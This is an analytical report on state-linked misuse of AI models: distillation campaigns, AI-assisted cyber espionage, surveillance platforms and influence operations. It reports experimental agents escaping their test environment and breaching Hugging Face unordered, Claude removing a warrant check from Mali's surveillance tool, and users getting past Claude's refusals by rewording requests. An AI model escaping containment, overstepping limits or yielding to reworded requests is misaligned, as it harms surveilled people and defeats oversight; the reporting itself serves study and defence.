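Five companies appear on both lists. The agencies also name StepFun, and Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is weaker corroboration than two independent lists would provide, because the US government and the developers share information. In April the White House had said it would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, according to ASIS International, a security industry association.

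The advisory also has problems. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1's release, so the agencies must have got the dates wrong or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use. These slips suggest that the agencies did not check the lists closely, but they do not undermine the whole case.

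### The replies

On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also complained that the United States was using security agencies to intervene in ordinary commerce.

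The ministry is right that distillation is normal, but Xinhua reports no response from it to the more serious allegations, which concern false accounts, stolen credentials and customers' data. The comparison with American companies is also weak where the Chinese models are open-weight, because their developers invite others to download and build on them.

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also not answered questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research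 institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added in September to its list of companies it accuses of copying.

Some researchers outside China have doubts too. Erik Cambria of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry", TechInformed reported. According to the same article, the disputed restrictions come from contracts rather than copyright law. A developer can close accounts for breach of contract but would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in China.

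### How much capability copying transfers

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much training on copied answers improves a model. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and comparing the results. The accused laboratories could do this but have no reason to publish the results.

Anthropic reports that its own distillation experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. These claims are plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task, but Anthropic gave no figures to support them.

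US officials describe the effect of distillation differently. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work and say it shortens development considerably. They add that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the copied data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more limited claim in April. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he said the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true if copied models do well on the abilities that buyers test and less well on others.

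Distillation probably saves the Chinese laboratories a good deal of time and money, but it is unknown how far behind they would be without it. Some appear to do more than copy, since Anthropic describes Alibaba and Zhipu using Claude to help build their own training systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion that China can "never get ahead" by distilling, reported by AP, would follow if these companies only copied.

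### Has anyone shown a state role?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not claim that the government encouraged or ordered the copying. Their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and abilities copied but give no evidence of official instructions. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies and does not say that Beijing directed them.

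Commercial motives are enough to explain this copying. A company that can get good training data for the price of some subscriptions will be tempted to buy it, whatever its government wants. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attempts to copy Gemini came from private companies and researchers around the world, and saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracked in 2025.

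Headlines have blurred the distinction between the Chinese state and entities based in China. The Washington Examiner reported in a headline that "China" was conducting espionage, but its summary of the Kratsios memo described the actors as foreign entities, primarily in China. A state may have directed the copying, but public evidence does not prove it.

A state can benefit from the copying of a model even if it did not order it. If Alibaba trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, the Chinese armed forces can download it, and so can any other army, including those of countries Anthropic would never serve. This availability matters more for efforts to deny states access to frontier models than who ordered the copying.

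### How far bans and other controls work

A ban stops a user from getting further help until they regain access, but it doesn't affect finished work. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and Mali's surveillance platform and the Yemeni engineers' simulation software could run without Claude. Bans most disrupt projects that still need the model every day, such as a hacking campaign in progress.

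**Region blocks** keep out casual users but cannot identify determined users who appear to be elsewhere. Moonshot, for example, used a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

**Identity checks** make each false account more expensive, which is a problem for anyone who needs thousands of them. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But a check that confirms a person's name gives little evidence of who employs them. One criminal group in Anthropic's report kept a stock of accounts that had already passed verification at other services. An intelligence agency should find the checks easier to pass than a copying campaign would, because it needs only a few accounts and may have real people willing to lend their names.

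Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning rather than the full text. If a developer alters responses to a customer it wrongly suspects, that customer gets worse answers and may not find out why.

**Chip export controls** restrict access to advanced chips. Training a frontier model and serving it to millions of people both take very large numbers of these chips, so a shortage slows both. Running a downloaded model for one government office takes far fewer. Distillation further weakens the controls because it avoids some of the computing that original research would need, although the copier still has to train its own model. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND,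 suggested to Rest of World that Anthropic may have published its claims partly to build a case against chip sales to China.

**Restricted release**, in which a developer offers a model only to approved customers, has the best record so far. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

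Strong safeguards on a public model have a more mixed record. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's precautions can lead copiers to use another company's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that is right, Fable's safeguards stopped Zhipu but not Moonshot. Kratsios had made the same accusation against Moonshot in July, and China's Foreign Ministry replied then that the country's AI progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Anthropic's account of Moonshot describes traffic mostly to its Opus models and does not mention Fable.

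Restricting a model also works only while no comparable model is freely available. The UK institute estimates that four to seven months after a developer restricts a model because of its cyber abilities, an open-weight model can roughly match those abilities.

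## Cyber espionage

Cyber espionage means breaking into computer systems to take information for a government. State-linked hackers have used AI models at every stage, mostly to do familiar tasks faster and against more targets. People still choose the victims and judge how useful the stolen material is. The most capable models have shown abilities in tests that investigators have not caught any state using, partly because few hackers can get those models.

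### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder studies a target, prepares tools, gets in, moves to more valuable systems, takes data and tries to stay unnoticed. The table shows how people and models divided this work in three operations: GTG-1002 (the automated campaign from November 2025), GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 (both from Anthropic's September 2026 report).

| Stage | What the model did | What people kept |
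|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Built lists of people and systems to approach | Which governments, industries and individuals to go after |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems exposed to the internet and gathered public information | The scope of the search |
| Preparing tools | Wrote and repaired malware, built phishing sites, looked for unknown flaws | The design of the workflow |
| Getting in | Sent phishing emails and ran attacks on weak systems | Approval in GTG-1002; closer involvement in GTG-10007 |
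| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | General direction |
| Taking data | Exported mailboxes and sorted the contents | Deciding what mattered; the final download in GTG-1002 |
| Staying in | Watched for detection and rebuilt malware that security products had recognised | Occasional changes to the instructions |

Automation mainly lets a small team attack more organisations at once. More automation does not necessarily mean more damage, and Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

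Most attackers also use models for less than the table suggests. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, and 65% used it to disguise code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through an already compromised network. The sample covers attackers of every skill level, so it is a better guide to hackers in general than to intelligence services.

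Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call movement through a network the strongest marker of a dangerous user. This finding is partly circular because their scoring gives such activity extra weight. Still, an attacker who lets a model act inside a victim's network is relying on it more than one who asks for help with a script.

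### GTG-20006: Ukraine and its drone suppliers

GTG-20006 is the best-documented case of a state-linked group using AI throughout an espionage operation. Anthropic judges it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz".

Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe. The true number is probably higher, because the operators scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

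The attackers were especially interested in drones. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking that software apart and learned how the product was built, which parts and suppliers it depended on, and details of an unannounced product. The list of suppliers could be as useful as the software to a country at war with Ukraine.

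The operators reached some people by breaking into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They redirected guests' connections to their own servers, which showed fake prompts meant to trick guests into installing malware. By combining hotel records with data from guests' devices, they could identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft's July 2026 report on the same method, which it called CaptiveCrunch, supports this part of the account but cannot show how much of the work Claude did.

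The operators also took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. They targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials in this way. A separate campaign against cloud email took messages from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

One of the largest thefts had no obvious connection with Ukraine. The operators stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic does not explain why they wanted the data. Any intelligence service could use identity records, for example to check who someone is or invent a cover story.

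Claude researched targets, set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs ran unattended to renew stolen access and collect files from victims' cloud storage. The operators chose each target and otherwise intervened mainly to edit the workflows' reusable instructions.

The most worrying part was a repair loop for malware. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's programs, then rewrote and retested any that were detected until nothing flagged them. Defenders normally force spies to build new tools by learning to recognise the old ones. Anthropic argues that the loop shifts this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory", but gives no figure for how often or how quickly it succeeded. The loop also doesn't address defences that look for suspicious behaviour, so a bank or ministry may still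 notice an intruder who, for example, copies every mailbox at night.

It is hard to say how much more Russia learned because of Claude. Claude probably saved the operators a great deal of labour, but if they did belong to Midnight Blizzard, they were already capable without it. The US government blames the intelligence service behind Midnight Blizzard for the 2020 SolarWinds operation, which reached several American government departments through a software update.

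### GTG-10007: students in Changsha

The Changsha operators, whose thirteen collection agents gathered material from US military websites, also ran a hacking operation. Anthropic tracks them as GTG-10007 and identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at one Chinese security company, Sangfor, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

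The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and reached a retailer's live systems, where it showed it could make changes. Its software also scanned government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

Its most impressive work was research into unknown flaws. Agents loaded the software from security products and network equipment, proposed possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested that code on copies in the group's laboratory, and tried again when an attempt failed. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws for which the maker has not yet issued a fix) in a month. Flaws found by models often turn out not to exist, but the operators confirmed several in one major security product and built working exploits for several families of network equipment.

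Anthropic says that the group focused its hands-on work exclusively on victims in China, but also that the group retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Perhaps the automated workflow took those records without an operator directing it. If so, the targets of the hands-on work are a poor guide to who was harmed.

It is unclear whether this was state use, but some evidence suggests it was. The group scanned foreign governments and collected material on military doctrine and regional defence, which an intelligence service would want. It also organised its work like a professional team, with shared tools and records that carried over between sessions. Anthropic calls the operation espionage.

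The domestic victims are harder to explain as state work, because a Chinese agency could probably demand students' records from a Chinese company and would have little obvious need for undergraduates to steal them. Practice, crime or unauthorised "research" would explain those intrusions better. The foreign scanning could also have had private motives. Students hoping for careers in offensive security could have copied the interests of their likely employers, and they might also have hoped to sell what they found.

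Anthropic publishes no evidence that an official employed, paid or instructed the group, so the group does not meet this report's definition of a state-linked actor. It may have been a prospective supplier to a state. This distinction makes little practical difference to the owners of the affected security products, since the group could sell a working exploit to an intelligence service after finishing the research.

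### Evidence from malware and victims

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, documented an early case without relying on an AI company's logs. In July 2025 it described LAMEHUG, malware that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware sent prewritten prompts to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through the hosting company Hugging Face. The model returned commands that the malware ran to collect information about the computer and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

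Anyone with a copy of LAMEHUG can read the requests inside it, so the use of AI is much easier to check than in GTG-20006. The benefit to the hackers is less clear, because the requests were fixed and the hackers could have written the commands into the program themselves. Getting the commands from a model may have made the malware harder to recognise, but it made the attack depend on an outside service that could cut off access.

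Other malware used against Ukraine contains similar traces. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs from Russia-linked intrusions that use large amounts of useless code to hide their purpose. Comments in CANFAIL identify which parts do nothing, and LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Google concluded that a language model had written the filler. This is persuasive, but it shows only that AI helped the hackers disguise their malware.

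Security companies have also found AI agents being used in intrusions. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed a DeepSeek model through the messaging service Telegram. The agent found targets, obtained tools and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work. The fact that an AI agent launched an attack is therefore not evidence that the attack succeeded. Speaking Chinese is also weak evidence that the hacker worked for a government.

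Taiwan may be an exception. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August 2026 that the island had suffered an autonomous AI attack. Tenable links the attack to six other incidents and says that attackers usually got in through weak or badly configured logins. This diagnosis may be right, but Tenable sells a product that looks for such weaknesses, and its post is weak evidence of who attacked Taiwan or how autonomous the attack was.

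### Old methods at higher speed

The main AI developers broadly agree that attackers use models to speed up known methods. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that hackers were adding AI to their existing methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and phishing, and exploited systems that lacked security updates.

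"No new technique" is less reassuring than it sounds, because an old technique can be more dangerous when attackers use it much faster and against many more targets. GTG-10007 used an old technique, looking for flaws in network equipment, and found some that nobody had reported before.

Google's evidence shows how AI speeds up espionage. In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an unattributed group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and credentials, then sent phishing emails to all those accounts, focusing on Ukraine and the defence sector. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get a reply. North Korean hackers posing as recruiters used the model to research jobs and salaries at defence companies. An experienced officer could do each of these tasks without AI, but more slowly,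 especially in a foreign language.

By May the work had become more technical. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The agents recorded what they learned about the targets and used that record to choose their next tool.

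Criminals, however, were behind the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations, which gave Google high confidence that a model had helped. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom the software should trust, and it let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Conventional scanners find crashes and unsafe inputs well but often miss this kind of error, because the code runs as written. A model can detect that the code contradicts what its author evidently intended.

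Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in November, Google's investigators found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system connected to several models. The system compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google had not previously seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person in the loop.

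This was a real step, but narrower than the phrase suggests, because the software's makers had already found and fixed the flaws, so the search could start from roughly the right place. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* adds that Google considers models particularly effective at working from known flaws, because finding an unknown one requires a much wider search. A person also had to set up the system, and one comment in Russian was a reminder to enter the model keys "here, not in the chat". The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither account connects the operator with a government.

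Google found evidence that a China-linked group was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage, according to Help Net Security. Suspected Chinese spies had also experimented with freely downloadable tools that connect an AI model to hacking software. Security testers use these tools legitimately. NTN24 reports that Google saw one of them, CAIRN, in intrusions aimed at the US aerospace sector, a traditional target for spies, but does not attribute the intrusions to a state.

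Figures on software flaws are consistent with faster attacks but do not prove that AI caused them. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026. The monthly average had been 8 in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, according to NTN24. A single month's count does not establish a trend, and defenders who use AI to search for intrusions may have found exploits that would once have gone unnoticed.

### What the best models can do in tests

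The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs. In May, a newer version completed it in six of ten.

The increase from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally capable models could easily differ by that much over ten runs. More importantly, either result requires very reliable work. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the run, three successes in ten would mean that the model passes each step about 96% of the time, and six in ten would mean about 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the calculation shows why a small gain in reliability can make long attacks much more likely to succeed.

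In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to receive that rating. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what the model can do without restraints, and does not mean that anyone has used it for espionage. OpenAI limits access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

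The clearest demonstration outside a test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* recounts the attack, which nobody had ordered, from OpenAI's account. The incident weakens one common objection to test results, that simulated networks are too easy to tell us much about real companies. However, Hugging Face is only one company, and the agents were not trying to stay hidden for months as a spy would.

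### Why observed misuse falls short

None of the hackers in Anthropic's September report used its Fable or Mythos models. The simplest explanation is that access to Mythos is restricted and both models have safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce the models' help with harmful cyber tasks. Test results for a restricted model, sometimes obtained with its safeguards removed, therefore overstate what a hacker with an ordinary account can do.

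Many spies also do not need the best model. If a ministry's staff enter their passwords on a fake login page, spies gain little from an agent that can complete a 32-step attack. Intelligence services may prefer weaker models that they run themselves.

An espionage operation can do its sponsor more harm than good if the victim discovers it and learns what the spies were after. Google found that the free attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", as Help Net Security quotes it, and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A criminal who wants a quick payment can accept that risk, but a spy who hopes to read a foreign ministry's email for years has much more to lose. Tests on simulated networks can miss this difference if they reward a model for completing the attack and do not penalize it for activity that defenders could detect.

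AI developers' reports may omit some cyber espionage, because they would not cover a spy service that ran an open-weight model privately. But its attacks would still have victims, and the companies that investigate break-ins have so far described much the same mix of automation and old methods as the AI developers have. A large hidden wave of far more advanced attacks is therefore unlikely, though there could be a few.

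The gap should narrow as open-weight models catch up. If they trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as the UK institute estimates, open-weight models comparable to the one it tested in April would have become available between August and November 2026. The estimate is based on earlier models and may not hold for Mythos. Even so, a government would be unwise to assume that restricted access will keep this level of ability from other states through 2027.

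### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers gain most from AI just after a software company releases a security update. The update protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a ministry takes ten days to install updates. It is safe if attackers need three weeks to write a working exploit, but exposed for nine days if a model writes one in a day.

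Defenders have the same models as attackers, and they can search their own source code for flaws before releasing it, while attackers often have to work from the finished product. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another called CodeMender to fix them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. When defenders find a flaw first, they can release a fix that protects everyone who installs it.

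The defenders' case is weakest on that condition. A large cloud company can update its own machines within hours, but a hospital may have to test an update against old equipment first, and a company that manages hotel Wi-Fi may have nobody whose main job is security. GTG-20006 reached Ukrainian officials through that kind of company, so poor security at a small supplier can expose officials even when their ministry is well protected.

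Attackers' models also create work for defenders when they produce exploits that do not work, because defenders cannot safely ignore an exploit until they have checked it. After the makers of PHP, a language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Help Net Security reports that security researchers had to check each one.

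Attackers can also gain access through their targets' own AI tools. North Korean hackers who broke into cryptocurrency companies changed the settings of the Claude Code assistant so that starting it would download a hidden program. This was theft more than espionage, but the method would work equally well against a defence contractor.

Khaama Press reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, concludes that defenders will also have to use agents or risk falling behind. He is probably right that people cannot check everything by hand, but Google announced an AI security product at the same time and benefits if customers agree with him.

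Government agencies have less commercial incentive than companies to exaggerate the threat. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX, one of the free attack tools, since at least August against organisations in government, defence, energy and other sectors. The warning confirms that the threat extends beyond the laboratory, but it does not show how much damage ARTEX has done.

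In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would make intrusions more effective and shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use, and that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The first two predictions have held up, and the third is close to being contradicted. The system on the exposed server automated a simple attack from start to finish, and Mythos Preview completed a complex one in simulation, but no public case shows a state fully automating a complex attack against a well-defended target.

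The centre also expected a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a larger number that do not. That divide seems a more useful focus than whether AI favours attack or defence overall. For the next few years, AI will probably favour defenders at the companies that write and run the most important software, and favour spies against many of the ministries, suppliers and individuals who depend on it.

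## Surveillance and influence operations

A state can usually monitor its own residents without hacking anyone, because it can order phone companies and registries to hand over their records. It is more often short of engineers to connect the records, analysts to read them, and translators for targets who live abroad. State-linked users have used frontier models for all of this work, and also to write propaganda and run the offices that publish it. There is good evidence that the models did these jobs, much weaker evidence that they let a small office replace a large one, and almost no evidence that the propaganda changed anyone's mind.

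### Building the system: Mali and Iran

A consultant in Bamako designed Mali's surveillance platform, Lakana 360, using a single Claude subscription. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three of the country's mobile operators, which together serve about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, it can also recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric register.

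An officer can enter a phone number and get a file without showing a warrant, because the consultant had Claude remove the check for one. The platform keeps its data indefinitely.

The figure of 25 million describes the platform's coverage, and Anthropic does not say how many dossiers the agency has produced or whether any led to an arrest. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, which makes the danger plausible, but Anthropic cites neither as evidence about the platform itself. Anthropic calls the consultant's link to the intelligence service "likely". PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement* (2026) repeats the company's findings without confirming them.

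In Iran, two units used 16 Claude accounts to build tools around a central case system called Arman. A person's file in Arman lists their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". Anthropic has high confidence that both units belonged to the paramilitary and domestic security apparatus.

One unit had seven departments and offices across the provinces. It gave Arman's source code to Claude and had Claude build a web interface. The other, based in Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its tools could unmask users of messaging services and match phone numbers to identities. It also released a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected the identities of social media users.

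The first unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, though it had reason to exaggerate when reporting to its superiors. Anthropic does not say how many of those files Claude helped with. The unit's analysis of 155,216 tweets is more informative because Claude carried it out. The analysis produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, but nobody has published a check of the list's accuracy.

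Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but built much of the surveillance software. This is hard for any developer to prevent, because a program that matches phone numbers to names looks much like an ordinary customer database, and its purpose may be clear only from who ordered it. Claude also helped another Iranian user design parts of a platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers.

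The best outside evidence about surveillance software concerns a private vendor. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, which was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, group and political leaning. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product in February 2023, citing a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. The brochure supports Anthropic's account of what the company sells, but it also shows that S2T was offering such a product before Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023, so Claude can't have been essential to it.

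### Reading the data: Chinese police and state security

The Chinese users mostly gave Claude material to read. The religious affairs operation that kept files on cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Tibetan Buddhists ran four streams of work at once. Its operator gave Claude sources in several languages, and Claude used them to fill in fixed Chinese-language templates. The operation also collected floor plans of religious buildings. One user told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, a claim that is useful evidence if true. Anthropic believes the operation was aligned with the government but gives no confidence level.

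A second group of accounts did what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", meaning the suppression of unrest and dissent. Anthropic linked them to three users:

- A municipal cyber police unit connected Claude Code to a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors.
- A police academy student drew up a list of ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements. Claude refused to write the student's weekly report at first, then produced the guidance after the student reworded the request.
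- A local state security bureau wrote daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It asked for the assembly point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

Anthropic considers the scouting of protest venues the most serious of these. Organisers usually publish a march's route, so Claude may have revealed nothing secret, but the concern is what a security bureau might do at the assembly point. Anthropic again gives no confidence level for the three users' ties to the state and cites no outside confirmation.

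In a third operation, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a contractor, Claude rewrote foreign news for government readers. It scored each article for political sensitivity and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. The pipeline handled 15 to just over 30 articles a day. One or two people could read that many, so Claude probably contributed speed and uniform wording more than scale.

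In October 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese government entities, including some that had asked ChatGPT to write proposals for large social media monitoring systems, Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* reported. These requests are weak evidence that anyone built the systems.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

The operator who looked for informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria knew no Arabic. The fighters had recently joined the new Syrian army, and China regards their units as terrorist. The operator first used tools other than Claude to extract conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels.

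Claude then turned the conversations into structured records in Chinese and profiled people who might be open to an approach because of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. The operator paid special attention to people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Only someone with help from China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage, so there is good reason to suspect a state customer.

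The approach lasted several days. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for mistakes in dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. The operator offered to pay for reports on the units. Anthropic suspects the results went to a case officer, but does not say that anyone agreed to inform.

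Claude declined requests for help with covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but not requests for profiling or recruitment messages. It also helped locate Uyghur businesses. Anthropic judges with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and cites no outside confirmation of the case.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar attempt. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT write flattering emails in which a fake consultancy offered paid work to American state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI could not tell whether the users sent the emails, and found no evidence of a reply.

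### How the Breakout Scale works

Recruitment depends on persuading one person, while most influence operations aim at a large audience. Investigators usually rate influence operations by how far their content spreads. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed the six-category system that both Anthropic and OpenAI now use. Nimmo later joined OpenAI's investigations team.

| Category | What has to happen | Recent example |
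|---|---|---|
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | Mass-produced political posts in Kenya (Anthropic) |
| Two | Content spreads on one platform, or sits on several without spreading | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) |
| Three | Content spreads to new communities on several platforms | Comments written for Russia's Rybar network (OpenAI) |
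| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Russian articles placed on African news sites (OpenAI) |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None in either company's report |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None in either company's report |

Nimmo measures "breakout", which occurs when people outside an influence operation pick up its content and carry it to a new audience. Investigators can observe breakout while an operation is running, but they cannot observe changes of opinion and often do not know what the operators wanted. In 2016, for example, Russian trolls organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt, but an outsider cannot tell whether the organisers were pleased with that result.

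An influence operation can reach a high category without a large audience. News editors published the Russian articles in Category Four, although three of the operation's Facebook pages had almost no followers. The articles appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed academic of whom OpenAI could not find any credible trace.

The scale also does not account for what would have happened without the operation. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that an operation has influence only if it makes people act differently than they otherwise would have. This is the right standard, though no developer has met it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure, such as harassment of a single dissident or testimony before a committee.

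### Russian radio in the Central African Republic

The influence operation with the strongest outside confirmation ran from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user had Claude turn talking points into daily scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The scripts favoured Russia and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. The user told Claude to remove stylistic habits that would reveal that an AI wrote the text.

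The operators also used Claude for personnel work. It wrote contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and criteria for scoring their articles. The operators did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The operation also forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

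Anthropic says the Russian state directed the operation but gives no confidence level. It links the user to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) supports much of this with 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents. It reports that Wagner created the radio station in 2017 and that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over Politology in December 2023. In Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*, a former propagandist described the organisation's cash payments and hidden intermediaries. All Eyes on Wagner's article does not mention Claude, so it confirms who ran the network but not how the network used Claude.

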